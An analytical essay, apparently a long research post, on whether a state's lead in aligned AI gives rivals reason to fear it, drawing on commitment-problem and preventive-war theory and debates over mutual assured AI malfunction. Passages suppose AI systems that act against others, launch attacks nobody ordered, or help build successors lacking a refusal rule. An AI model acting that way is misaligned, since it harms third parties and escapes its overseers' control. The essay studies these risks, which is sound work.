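1. A large enough lead in AI may bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, which allows one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so.
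2. An aligned AI serves its owner, so the owner decides how to use the advantage.
3. The owner cannot bind its future self. Whatever it promises now, it will later have the power to break the promise, and perhaps a motive.
4. States that are behind therefore have reason to fear even a leader that means well.

The conclusion concerns only what those states have reason to fear. It does not say what they will do about it.

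The second premise follows from the definition of alignment, although a developer could try to build an AI that puts some principle above its owner's wishes. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives reasons to expect obedience instead. People who run AI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values to humanity's. Obedience is probably also easier to build than good values, and it lets developers correct their mistakes. Political scientists call the third premise a *commitment problem*, and they worked out its logic while trying to explain wars.

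### What better information could cure

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why governments fight when both should gain by agreeing on a settlement that reflects the war's likely result and avoids its destruction. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the first would win a war with probability 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. The first state prefers any share above 0.6 to war, and the second prefers to let it have any share below 0.8, so both prefer any division between those two points to war.

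Rival states may fail to agree partly because each knows things the other does not and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Tsar's advisers thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese government had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan meant to win could have spoiled the plan. A state whose AI could break into a rival's military network would face the same difficulty, since a convincing demonstration might show the rival which vulnerability to fix.

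Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. In his model of preventive war, neither state has secrets, their motives never change, and each knows that the other would like to avoid fighting. They may still fail to agree if one is growing stronger, because nothing can stop the rising state from demanding more later. The declining state fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an attack.

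Fearon's example is the period before 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pressed it anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think this logic caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

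The two explanations separate the fears that inspection or espionage might relieve from those that they would leave in place.

| What the state behind fears | Could better information settle it? |
|---|---|
| The lead is larger than it looks | Largely, if the leader can show its size without giving away its methods |
| The AI does not obey its owner | In principle, with better tests than exist in late 2026 |
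| The leader's present government is aggressive | In part |
| That government will change once nobody can resist it | Hardly, since its members may not know this themselves |
| Its successors will be aggressive | No |
| Any leader, once stronger, will drive harder bargains | No, since both sides already expect it |

### Large and sudden shifts in power

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that such bargains break down when power shifts by a large amount at once. In his version of the model, two states repeatedly divide the income from a territory. Fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value, and one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ.

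To keep the declining state from fighting, the rising state must offer it at least as much as it would gain by fighting. The rising state can give up everything in dispute today, but it can credibly promise only the part of later years' income that it could not then win by force. If both states care enough about the future, its best offer is too small whenever Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the value (*d* = 0.2), a jump (Δ) of more than 0.25 is enough.

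The pace of the shift in power matters as well as its total size. If an AI breakthrough raised a country's chance of victory by 0.4 in one step, the condition would hold. If the same rise came in four well-separated steps of 0.1, the condition would not hold at any of them. The weaker side would make concessions at each step, because resisting would never be the better option, and would end up with the same poor bargain. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have more reason to worry about this mechanism than people who expect steady progress.

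Under the formula, weaker states also have some protection. If war would destroy half the value or more, no jump is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. Even a state that was certain to win would leave its rival a share of about *d*, because a war to take that share would destroy about as much as the state gained. But this assumes that war is as destructive after the shift as before it, and AI might change that.

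Suppose two states are evenly matched today and war would destroy half of what is at stake. Fighting now is then worth 0.25 to each. If one later became certain to win with the same destruction, it would leave the other 0.5, so waiting would be better. If AI let it win while destroying only 5 per cent, it would leave the other 0.05, so fighting now would be better. This extension is not in Powell's article, but it suggests that states that are behind should worry at least as much about AI making conquest less destructive as about AI making victory likely.

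Sometimes states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. American officials have a similar reason to hesitate over selling advanced chips to China. Powell, drawing on work by Fearon, shows that this kind of bargaining need not break down if small concessions have small effects. The danger is that a single concession causes a large jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. AI would have such a threshold if a certain number of chips were enough to build a system that could rapidly improve itself, but nobody knows whether one exists.

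Fearon also mentions that a rising state can avoid this problem by handing over some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others make compensating gains. AI is easier to share than territory because a state can give away a copy and keep the original. Chinese laboratories already publish the weights of strong models. But a shared system would also have more owners who might misuse it, and American chip policy in late 2026 is meant to preserve a lead.

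### Why a sincere promise may not last

In Fearon's model, the rising state's power changes while its motives stay the same. Patell and Guest consider changes in both for the United States, which they call the *power shift* and *type shift* problems, respectively.

A promise is credible if the penalty for breaking it would outweigh the gain. The power shift problem is that penalties large enough to deter a country today may be far too small once it has a decisive advantage. A sum of money that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. A bad reputation hurts a state because other states can retaliate or refuse to cooperate, but they might have little leverage over a state that dominated them. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if their country gained from it. Patell and Guest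 examine costly signals of restraint as one remedy, but an aggressive government could often send the same signals, and it would gain even more than a restrained one from winning its rivals' trust.

The type shift problem is a version of Rosato's point that leaders and their intentions change, and the prospect of overwhelming power makes it more serious. No current leader has ever held a decisive advantage of this kind, so their experience is a poor guide to how they would behave with one. Patell and Guest think rivals may therefore assume the worst.

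How much uncertainty a rival can tolerate depends on how much worse exploitation would be than conflict. Let *p* be the chance that the leading state's restrained government turns aggressive before its AI advantage arrives, *V* the rival's loss if the leader then exploits that advantage, and *c* the rival's loss from a conflict now. Waiting brings an expected loss of *pV*, so the rival should wait only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as conflict, the rival can accept a risk of at most 10 per cent.

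A government can also turn aggressive after it gains an advantage from aligned AI. If the chance of this were 3 per cent each year, the cumulative risk would pass 10 per cent after about three and a half years and reach 26 per cent after ten. If the advantage were permanent, the rival would have to trust every later government as well as the first.

### What proof of alignment would change

A rival could still have reason to fear a leading state's AI after a perfect alignment test. Suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned and would harm it and, if the AI is aligned, a 30 per cent chance that the leader would use it against the rival. The total chance of harm is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 per cent. Proof that the AI is aligned would lower this to 30 per cent. Proof that the leader would never use the AI against the rival would lower it further, to 20 per cent.

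Proof of alignment can also increase a rival's fear, because it shows that the owner, if hostile, has a weapon that works. Suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the system is misaligned. A misaligned system would harm the rival only one time in ten, perhaps because it would usually just fail at its task, while the owner of an aligned system would have a 60 per cent chance of using it to exploit the rival. The total risk to the rival is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 50 per cent, and proof of alignment raises it to 60 per cent.

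Suppose a state's AI has a chance *m* of being misaligned. A misaligned system would harm the rival with probability *h*, and the owner of an aligned system would use it to exploit the rival with probability *e*. The rival's total risk is then *mh* + (1 − *m*)*e*. Proof that the system is aligned makes the risk *e*, a change of *m*(*e* − *h*). The proof therefore reassures the rival only if a misaligned AI would be more dangerous to it than the owner of an aligned one.

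| Chance that a misaligned AI harms the rival | Chance that the owner exploits an aligned AI | Fear before proof | Fear after proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 44% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The top row is probably closer to superintelligence, because a misaligned superintelligence would presumably endanger everyone. The bottom row better fits a system that is powerful in its owner's hands but could not seize power by itself.

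These percentages weight all harms equally. If the rival considered the harm from a misaligned AI twice as bad as exploitation, proof would cut its expected loss from 0.64 to 0.30 in the top row but still raise it from 0.52 to 0.60 in the bottom row.

The calculation also assumes that proof of alignment does not affect the owner's behaviour. The owner would see the test results too, and might become bolder. In the first example, if proof raised the chance of exploitation from 30 to 45 per cent, the rival would be slightly more afraid than before.

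Powell describes a case in which a government became more willing to fight as it learned more about its rival. In the late 1930s, British officials did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Inspecting a foreign AI project could likewise confirm a government's worst suspicion about the project's owner.

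### An AI that would refuse

The second premise would fail if the leader built an AI that refused to help subjugate other countries, whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest find four difficulties with this idea. Nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably. Rivals would face the usual problems of checking the known systems and ruling out hidden ones. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that its owner could turn into weapons. The AI might also help build a successor that would not refuse.

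Reliability is hard to achieve because an owner can keep trying. If an AI refused nine in ten improper requests, and each attempt were independent, an owner who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have an 88 per cent chance of getting help at least once.

Each system could be built to help develop a successor only if the successor kept the rule. This would make the rule very hard to remove, as intended, but developers also need to be able to change an AI's goals if they discover a mistake. The same technique could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones. A similar disagreement arose in the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, where one reader proposed giving AI systems an artificial conscience and another objected that nobody might be able to correct it if its values turned out to be wrong.

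The refusal binds the leading state only if that state cannot remove it. But then the AI is no longer fully aligned with its owner, and the state has to accept a loss of control that most safety research tries to prevent.

Limits on weapons might be easier to arrange than limits on a general-purpose AI. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Both sides would have reason to deceive such a system, the owner to unlock it and the enemy to keep it locked. A weapon that disabled itself on entering another country's airspace would need only to track its own location. But these limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the leader's arsenal and the rival could confirm that nobody had tampered with them.

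### A lead of a few months

The best public American and Chinese models are only months apart, which makes a lasting advantage seem less likely. A short lead in AI models may also produce only a short lead in weapons. In a 2025 chapter for the Perry World House collection, Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design has to pass through factories, production decisions and military organisations. If a new weapon took three years to field, and a follower started six months later and worked at the same pace, the leader would have it alone for only six months.

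This is less reassuring for cyber operations, which need no factories. A lead could also grow if the leading state used its AI to build still better AI or to sabotage the follower.

A short lead could create a separate danger because the leader's relative power would soon decline. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today and expects this to fall to 50 per cent when the follower catches up. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the expected drop of 0.3 exceeds Powell's threshold of 0.25. The leader would then have a reason to use its advantage before losing it, even if it would have been content with a rival that was equal from the start. The follower cannot bind itself either, so it cannot credibly promise to be moderate after catching up.

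A war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than a fifth of what is at stake, so states might not be very tempted to start one. They would be more tempted by less destructive kinds of pressure, such as sabotage or an ultimatum over a disputed territory.

### A leader with a record of restraint

A government's past restraint is some evidence of how it will act, but aggressive governments also hold back when aggression is dangerous. Patell and Guest note that at some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war. It did so while the Soviet Union could retaliate, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act without that threat.

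Suppose a peaceful government always shows restraint in a crisis, and an aggressive one does so nine times in ten because it fears the consequences. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely would, after seeing restraint in ten crises, be about 74 per cent confident that the government is peaceful. This assumes the crises are independent and the same kind of government was in charge throughout. A record built up by several administrations is weaker evidence about the next one.

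Laws and institutions may last longer than individual leaders, but lawmakers wrote many of them with older kinds of war in mind. A bill that Congress considered in 2014 but did not pass would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict". Patell and Guest observe that its definition covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops in combat and end in an afternoon. The example suggests how a country's laws could stay in force without restraining such an attack.

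### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect those behind

In his 2025 chapter, Fearon disputes the first premise. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even if it is otherwise weak. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI could remove this protection only by enabling a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. He argues that neither is likely.

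A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. Suppose the target had 200 weapons and the attacker could destroy each with 99 per cent reliability. If the failures were independent, there would still be an 87 per cent chance that at least one weapon survived. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance would be 18 per cent. AI might conceivably raise reliability that much, but the defender could respond with decoys or more launchers. But a single flaw in the command network might disable many weapons at once, which is why Fearon recommends isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks.

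A perfect defence would be harder still. Fearon points out that a state worried about missile defence could deliver weapons in other ways, such as by smuggling them into the enemy's country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. If AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move some submarines to large inland lakes.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the same question in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. According to a summary by the interviewer, Rodriguez, they agreed that an AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence could give its owner an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others. They consider it an open question whether AI will be able to do this. Patell and Guest cite an earlier article by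 Lalwani and Winter-Levy as one of the works suggesting that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold first.

Pimpale (2026) is more worried than Fearon. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance, and that a successful first strike could begin and end a war between great powers within hours. The two disagree partly about timing. Fearon relies on countermeasures, some of which would take years to build. These would protect a state that noticed the danger early, but might come too late if its rival's abilities improved suddenly and in secret.

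Fearon seems to have the stronger argument about a complete disarming strike, because the attacker needs near-perfect success on the first attempt and the defender needs only a few surviving weapons. In Powell's model, those weapons keep *d* high after the shift in power, so a state that is behind can expect tolerable terms.

Proof of alignment becomes more valuable if nuclear deterrence holds, because the threat of retaliation against an owner's cities might not deter a misaligned AI that doesn't care about them. Suppose deterrence lowers the chance of exploitation in the first example from 30 to 6 per cent but leaves the danger from a misaligned system unchanged. The total chance of harm is then about 25 per cent, and proof of alignment would reduce it to 6 per cent.

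States could still have reason to fear a rival's lead in AI despite nuclear deterrence. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that do can use them to protect their survival but have more trouble making credible nuclear threats over lesser interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker seize territory of marginal importance, and that better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan early in a war. A lead could therefore change the terms of the peace without bringing world domination, and the declining state in his 1995 model fears that kind of change.

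Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, adds that governments act on what they believe about a technology. A rival might fear a disarming strike even if one were technically impossible. Fearon responds to unlimited speculation by arguing that if AI could do anything, including control minds, no country would have a defence, and nobody could trust even their own government with such a system. That is a good reason for planners to set the most extreme cases aside, but they may not.

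### Why fear need not lead to conflict

A lead in aligned AI may frighten other countries without making conflict much more likely. If one country pulled far ahead very quickly, the others might have no useful way to resist. If several countries advanced together, none would have a decisive lead. The dangerous case is in between, when the countries that are behind can see a large advantage coming and still have time to interfere.

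AI rivalry is also largely a contest of quality. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that such arms races are less likely to end in war than contests over numbers, because a new invention can change who is ahead, so no side can count on keeping its lead. Fearon suggests that fear of hacking could also have a calming effect, because both sides may lose confidence in complicated operations if each suspects the other has hacked its military systems. He also guesses that AI will favour defence on the battlefield, since an attacker still has to cross open ground.

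These are reasonable grounds for doubting that AI will cause a war, though hidden intrusions would also make any agreement harder to enforce. They are a weaker reply to the original argument. China's leaders might decide that attacking American data centres was hopeless and still expect a much stronger United States to dictate terms on trade or Taiwan. They would have no reason to expect otherwise even if American AI were perfectly aligned.

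## Fear of attack and the case for striking first

Political scientists distinguish two motives for striking first. A state attacks *preemptively* when it believes the other side is about to strike, as Israel said it did in 1967 when it destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground. A state attacks *preventively* when it expects the other side to become strong enough to dictate terms later, even if the other side has no plans for war.

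AI could provoke either kind of attack. If a rival is a year away from finishing a dangerous system, a state may consider attacking to stop it. Once the rival has a system that could blind the state's radar in minutes, the state has to consider striking first in every crisis.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how one side could attack preemptively even when both prefer peace. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave.

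1. Each would rather shoot than be shot, so whoever expects a shot has a reason to fire first.
2. The householder thinks the burglar might fire out of fright.
3. The burglar can guess that the householder thinks this, and so expects a shot in self-defence.
4. The householder can guess that too, which is one more reason to fire.

Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Its danger depends on the advantage of going first. If a state would lose 40 by striking first and 100 by waiting while its rival struck, it should strike once it puts the chance of a rival attack above 40 per cent. If both sides' forces could survive a first strike and hit back, so that even the attacker lost 90, the state would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would attack. Schelling therefore saw some benefit in the enemy also having weapons that could survive an attack. Baliga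 and Sjöström's bargaining model, described earlier, leads to a similar conclusion.

Schelling also considered warning systems that sometimes raise false alarms. Such systems can turn mild suspicion into war, as an invented example illustrates. Two governments each have a system that detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. Each government will strike if an alarm leaves it at least 40 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

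| | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|
| **Believed chance of attack that day** | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **The same after an alarm** | 43% | 22% |
| **After an alarm, allowing for the other side's false alarms** | 64% | 56% |

Initially, only the first government would act on an alarm. The second government knows this, and knows that its rival's system gives a false alarm on about one day in a hundred, so its estimate of the daily risk of attack rises from 0.3 to about 1.3 per cent. That is enough to make it act on its own alarms, which gives the first government more to fear as well. Neither wants a war, but each day there is a 2 per cent chance that a false alarm will start one, and over a month-long crisis the chance is about 45 per cent.

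Doubt about a rival's AI could start the same process. If the second government thought there was an extra half a percentage point of risk each day that the rival's AI would launch an attack nobody had ordered, it would act on an alarm even if it did not worry about the rival's false alarms. A sincere message from the rival's leaders would not remove this risk, because they might not know what their AI was about to do.

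AI can also produce false alarms. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, a chatbot's report nearly misled the United States into a clash. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the model was under direct human supervision at the time. The report concerned nuclear parts for Iran, not an attack by China, so this was not a case of reciprocal fear. But a second analyst had time to reread the report, and a government that expected an attack within minutes might not have taken that time.

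### First-strike games in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested whether fear alone can make people attack. In their game, described in *Preemptive strike*, two players each have some money and a button. Pressing the button takes a little money from the player who presses it and much more from the other, who can then no longer press theirs. Attacking brings no profit, so both players keep the most money if neither presses.

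A player's only selfish reason to attack is fear that the other player will. If an attack costs the attacker 1 unit and the victim 10, a player who cares only about money should attack if they believe the other is more than 10 per cent likely to. A significant proportion of the participants did attack. Simunovic's thesis on this research, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, stresses that the mere presence of a threat could prompt an attack, even when it was unreasonable to expect the other player to carry out the threat.

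*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a further experiment, with 176 participants, that separated fear from spite as motives for attacking. Fear led to attacks, but spite did not. In the 2013 study, participants attacked at similar rates whether or not the other player belonged to the same arbitrary group, so group loyalty did not explain the attacks either.

In the game used in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players accumulated earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, could earn much less afterwards and could no longer strike back. Four versions of the game separated the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. The players showed no pure spite but strongly feared it in others, and mutual trust reduced hostility.

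These results support Schelling's claim that fear can be enough to prompt an attack, but they are weak evidence of how often states would attack. In both games a first strike disarms the victim completely, whereas a nuclear-armed victim could retaliate. The players also risked only a modest sum of money and had no diplomats or generals to advise them. Involving more people might not make attacks less likely, however. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that belonging to a group makes people greedier and that facing a group makes them more afraid.

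Later experiments come closer to relations between states. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports a game in which players could buy weapons and the better-armed player could strike. Deterrence worked better when neither player could see how many weapons the other had. A side that doesn't know whether it is stronger has a reason not to attack, so opacity may prevent some attacks as well as cause others.

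The same economists studied prevention with a laboratory game in *Preventive Wars* (2022). A rising player twice offered to divide a sum, and a declining player could accept or fight. The declining player was less likely to win a fight the second time. As the theory of commitment problems predicts, declining players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself to a later offer. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting, which is encouraging for the US–China dialogue, though no laboratory game includes a shift in power that might be permanent.

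### When a preventive attack would pay

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to believe before a preventive attack made sense. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will gain dominance and abuse it, *L* the loss if that happens, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, and *K* the cost of the war. Waiting brings an expected loss of *qL*. Attacking brings *K* for certain, plus a remaining danger of *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. The attack therefore pays only if

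*q* × *s* × *L* > *K*.

With *L* at 100, the government would have to put *q* above these levels.

| Cost of war | Attack works half the time (*s* = 0.5) | Attack works nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 10 | 20% | 11% |
| *K* = 30 | 60% | 33% |
| *K* = 60 | No belief is enough | 67% |

The bottom row is closest to a war between nuclear powers, and *K* might be even higher. But a government that reasons from the worst case sets *q* at 100 per cent. It would hold back only in the one case where nothing could justify an attack, and would attack in all the others, including some where it thought the danger was remote.

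If an attack only delayed the rival's project by a year, *s* would be close to zero, unless the attacker used that year to catch up or reach an agreement. A failed attack could also raise *q*, because the rival might be angrier and more inclined to use any advantage it later gained.

Covert sabotage may look more attractive than war. If it involved a loss of 3 and had a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project, it would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above 15 per cent. However, a 30 per cent risk that the sabotage would lead to a war with a loss of 30 would raise the expected loss from 3 to 12 and the threshold to 60 per cent. A government that underestimated this risk could start a war it would not have chosen.

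### Where doubt about alignment enters

If the rival's project succeeded, its AI might act against others, or its government might use an obedient AI against them. If *w* is the chance that the project succeeds, *q* becomes *w* times the total risk described earlier, *mh* + (1 − *m*)*e*.

In the earlier example, proof of alignment lowered the total risk from 44 to 30 per cent. If the project is 90 per cent likely to succeed, *q* is about 40 per cent without that proof and 27 per cent with it. When *K* is 30 and *s* is 0.9, the threshold for attack is 33 per cent, so attacking is the better choice only without proof. Doubt about alignment alone could therefore decide whether there is a war, even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

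Proof of alignment does not always help. In the earlier case where a misaligned AI would usually fail at its task and a hostile owner was the main danger, proof would raise *q* from 45 to 54 per cent.

The two dangers also leave a government with different alternatives to attacking. A misaligned AI threatens its owner too, so a rival might stop the project itself if it received convincing evidence of the fault. But it would have reason to doubt evidence from a competitor that wanted it to slow down. If the danger is that the rival's government will use an obedient AI to dominate others, this option is unavailable because there is no fault to report.

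### Attacking a project that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines uncertain power shifts. In many models of preventive war, power shifts for reasons no government chose, such as population growth. Debs and Monteiro observed that most large and rapid shifts result from a government's decision to arm, which changes the logic of preventive war.

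1. If rivals could see the decision immediately, they could threaten war, and the government would decide not to arm.
2. If they cannot see it, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact.
3. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

They illustrated the argument with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, after which investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons that the United States had feared. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a paper on imperfect information and conflict, cites their work among the accounts that treat fear and misperception as a major cause of that war.

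Debs and Monteiro also reached the surprising conclusion that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit a state that isn't arming. The reason follows from the threshold above, if one assumes that a secret project would certainly bring dominance and abuse. A government whose spies find nothing will attack only if it still thinks a secret project is likely enough to justify it. If the rival armed often enough to make an attack clearly worthwhile, it would always be attacked and would do better to stop. If it armed too rarely to justify an attack, it could arm safely and so would arm more often. The two sides therefore settle at the point where the government is just willing to attack.

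With *K* at 30 and *s* at 0.5, that point is a 60 per cent chance of a secret project, so 40 per cent of attacks without evidence hit an innocent state. When *s* is 0.9, the point falls to 33 per cent, and two-thirds of such attacks hit an innocent state. This is because the better weapon deters more of the states that would otherwise have armed, so more of the remaining suspects are innocent.

The United States and China both build advanced AI openly, for commercial as well as military reasons. In one way this makes matters worse than they were with Iraq's weapons. Spies looking for a bomb programme might find nothing, but they will always find AI and then have to judge how advanced it is and what it is for. But open commercial progress also gives each side reason to expect the other to improve, so a new model is less of a shock than a secret weapons plant.

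### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a strategy for keeping the peace on the threat of preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

1. If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, the survival of other states is in danger.
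2. If the state keeps control, it can dominate the others, so their survival is still in danger.
3. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they expect.
4. AI projects are vulnerable enough for them to do so.
5. Knowing this, no state will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see some of what happens inside.

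The first two premises are the most extreme form of the fear of an aligned lead, and they make alignment almost irrelevant to the decision to attack. If a misaligned AI and the owner of an aligned one were equally certain to do harm, *q* would equal *w*, the chance that the rival succeeds. Inspectors could then prove the AI perfectly obedient without changing the decision.

The second premise is weaker than the first, because an owner that could dominate others might choose not to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states cannot trust rivals with such power, and that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in American assurances. They are probably right about Russia, but a government can distrust a rival without expecting that rival to try to dominate it.

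The size of the expected loss matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue rivals without disturbing that balance. If subnuclear dominance meant a loss of 40 instead of 100, a war that caused a loss of 30 would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 83 per cent, even with *s* at 0.9. The case for attack therefore rests mostly on fear of a strategic monopoly, which Fearon thinks unlikely.

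Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threatened sabotage as preemption and self-defence because, they argue, a bid for total dominance is itself coercive. Such sabotage is usually called prevention, since the rival need not be about to attack anyone. Governments and lawyers accept preemption much more readily than prevention.

### The objections from RAND and the reply

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal within days of its release in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for acting.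 Each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have taken, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to the state. If sabotage is 90 per cent likely to succeed, the state will stop only if successful sabotage would also cause it at least 11 units of further harm. If sabotage works half the time, the further harm must be at least 100 units. A threat of limited sabotage would therefore deter only if sabotage were very reliable. A heavier punishment could deter more, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

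Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. On feasibility, they point to huge data centres, weak security at laboratories and fragile supply chains. They do offer a threshold, an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The critic David Abecassis thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

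They also argue that a threshold need not be exact. The United States has never defined how large a cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a country, while automating research is gradual and happens indoors. A government could cross the line without intending to, or face sabotage while still well short of it.

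Proponents of sabotage threats argue that even if a determined state would not stop, the threats could still steer it away from the most dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the state continued despite mild sabotage and refused to negotiate, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. That inference is doubtful, because a state that feared its rivals would also protect its laboratories and refuse to open them, so its refusal would not show whether it was hostile or afraid.

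On balance, Hendrycks and Khoja are right, against their critics, that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. Their claim that threats would make the temptation safer is less convincing. The proposal depends on good information, but rivals find it hardest to agree on the measures that would supply it, such as inspection and constant communication.

### Restraint and resilience

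Mazarr proposes a strategy called *Resilient Equilibrium*, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. He does not expect the promises to achieve much alone, because there is too little trust, and he puts resilience at the centre of the plan. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict it.

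Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly, with large gains in some fields and few in others, so that no single moment would offer one side complete control. If he is right, *q* stays low at every stage and attacking is never worthwhile. If AI research suddenly sped up, his plan would offer less protection. He accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a government that expected a sudden leap might be tempted to attack.

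Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most directly about whether states should protect their AI industries. Mazarr wants states to disperse, conceal and harden their facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, since it might signal a bid for dominance. Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace came from each side's inability to disarm the other, not from a constant threat to do so.

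The threshold suggests that both are partly right. Suppose hardening lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4, and the rival puts *q* at 50 per cent. While the work is under way, attacking would bring an expected loss of 35 and waiting 50, so the rival would have a reason to strike before the hardening is complete. Afterwards, attacking would bring an expected loss of 60, so the rival would wait. If *q* were 20 per cent, waiting would be better both during the work and after it. Hardening is therefore safest when states do it early, before they are badly frightened of each other.

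### How likely a preventive attack is

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and gives his confidence in each. He assumes the United States is the leader, but the logic would apply to any pair of rivals.

| Claim | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect it |
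| If so, China will act to delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | It may fear retaliation or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States will back down | 60% | It may move its projects underground or think China is bluffing |

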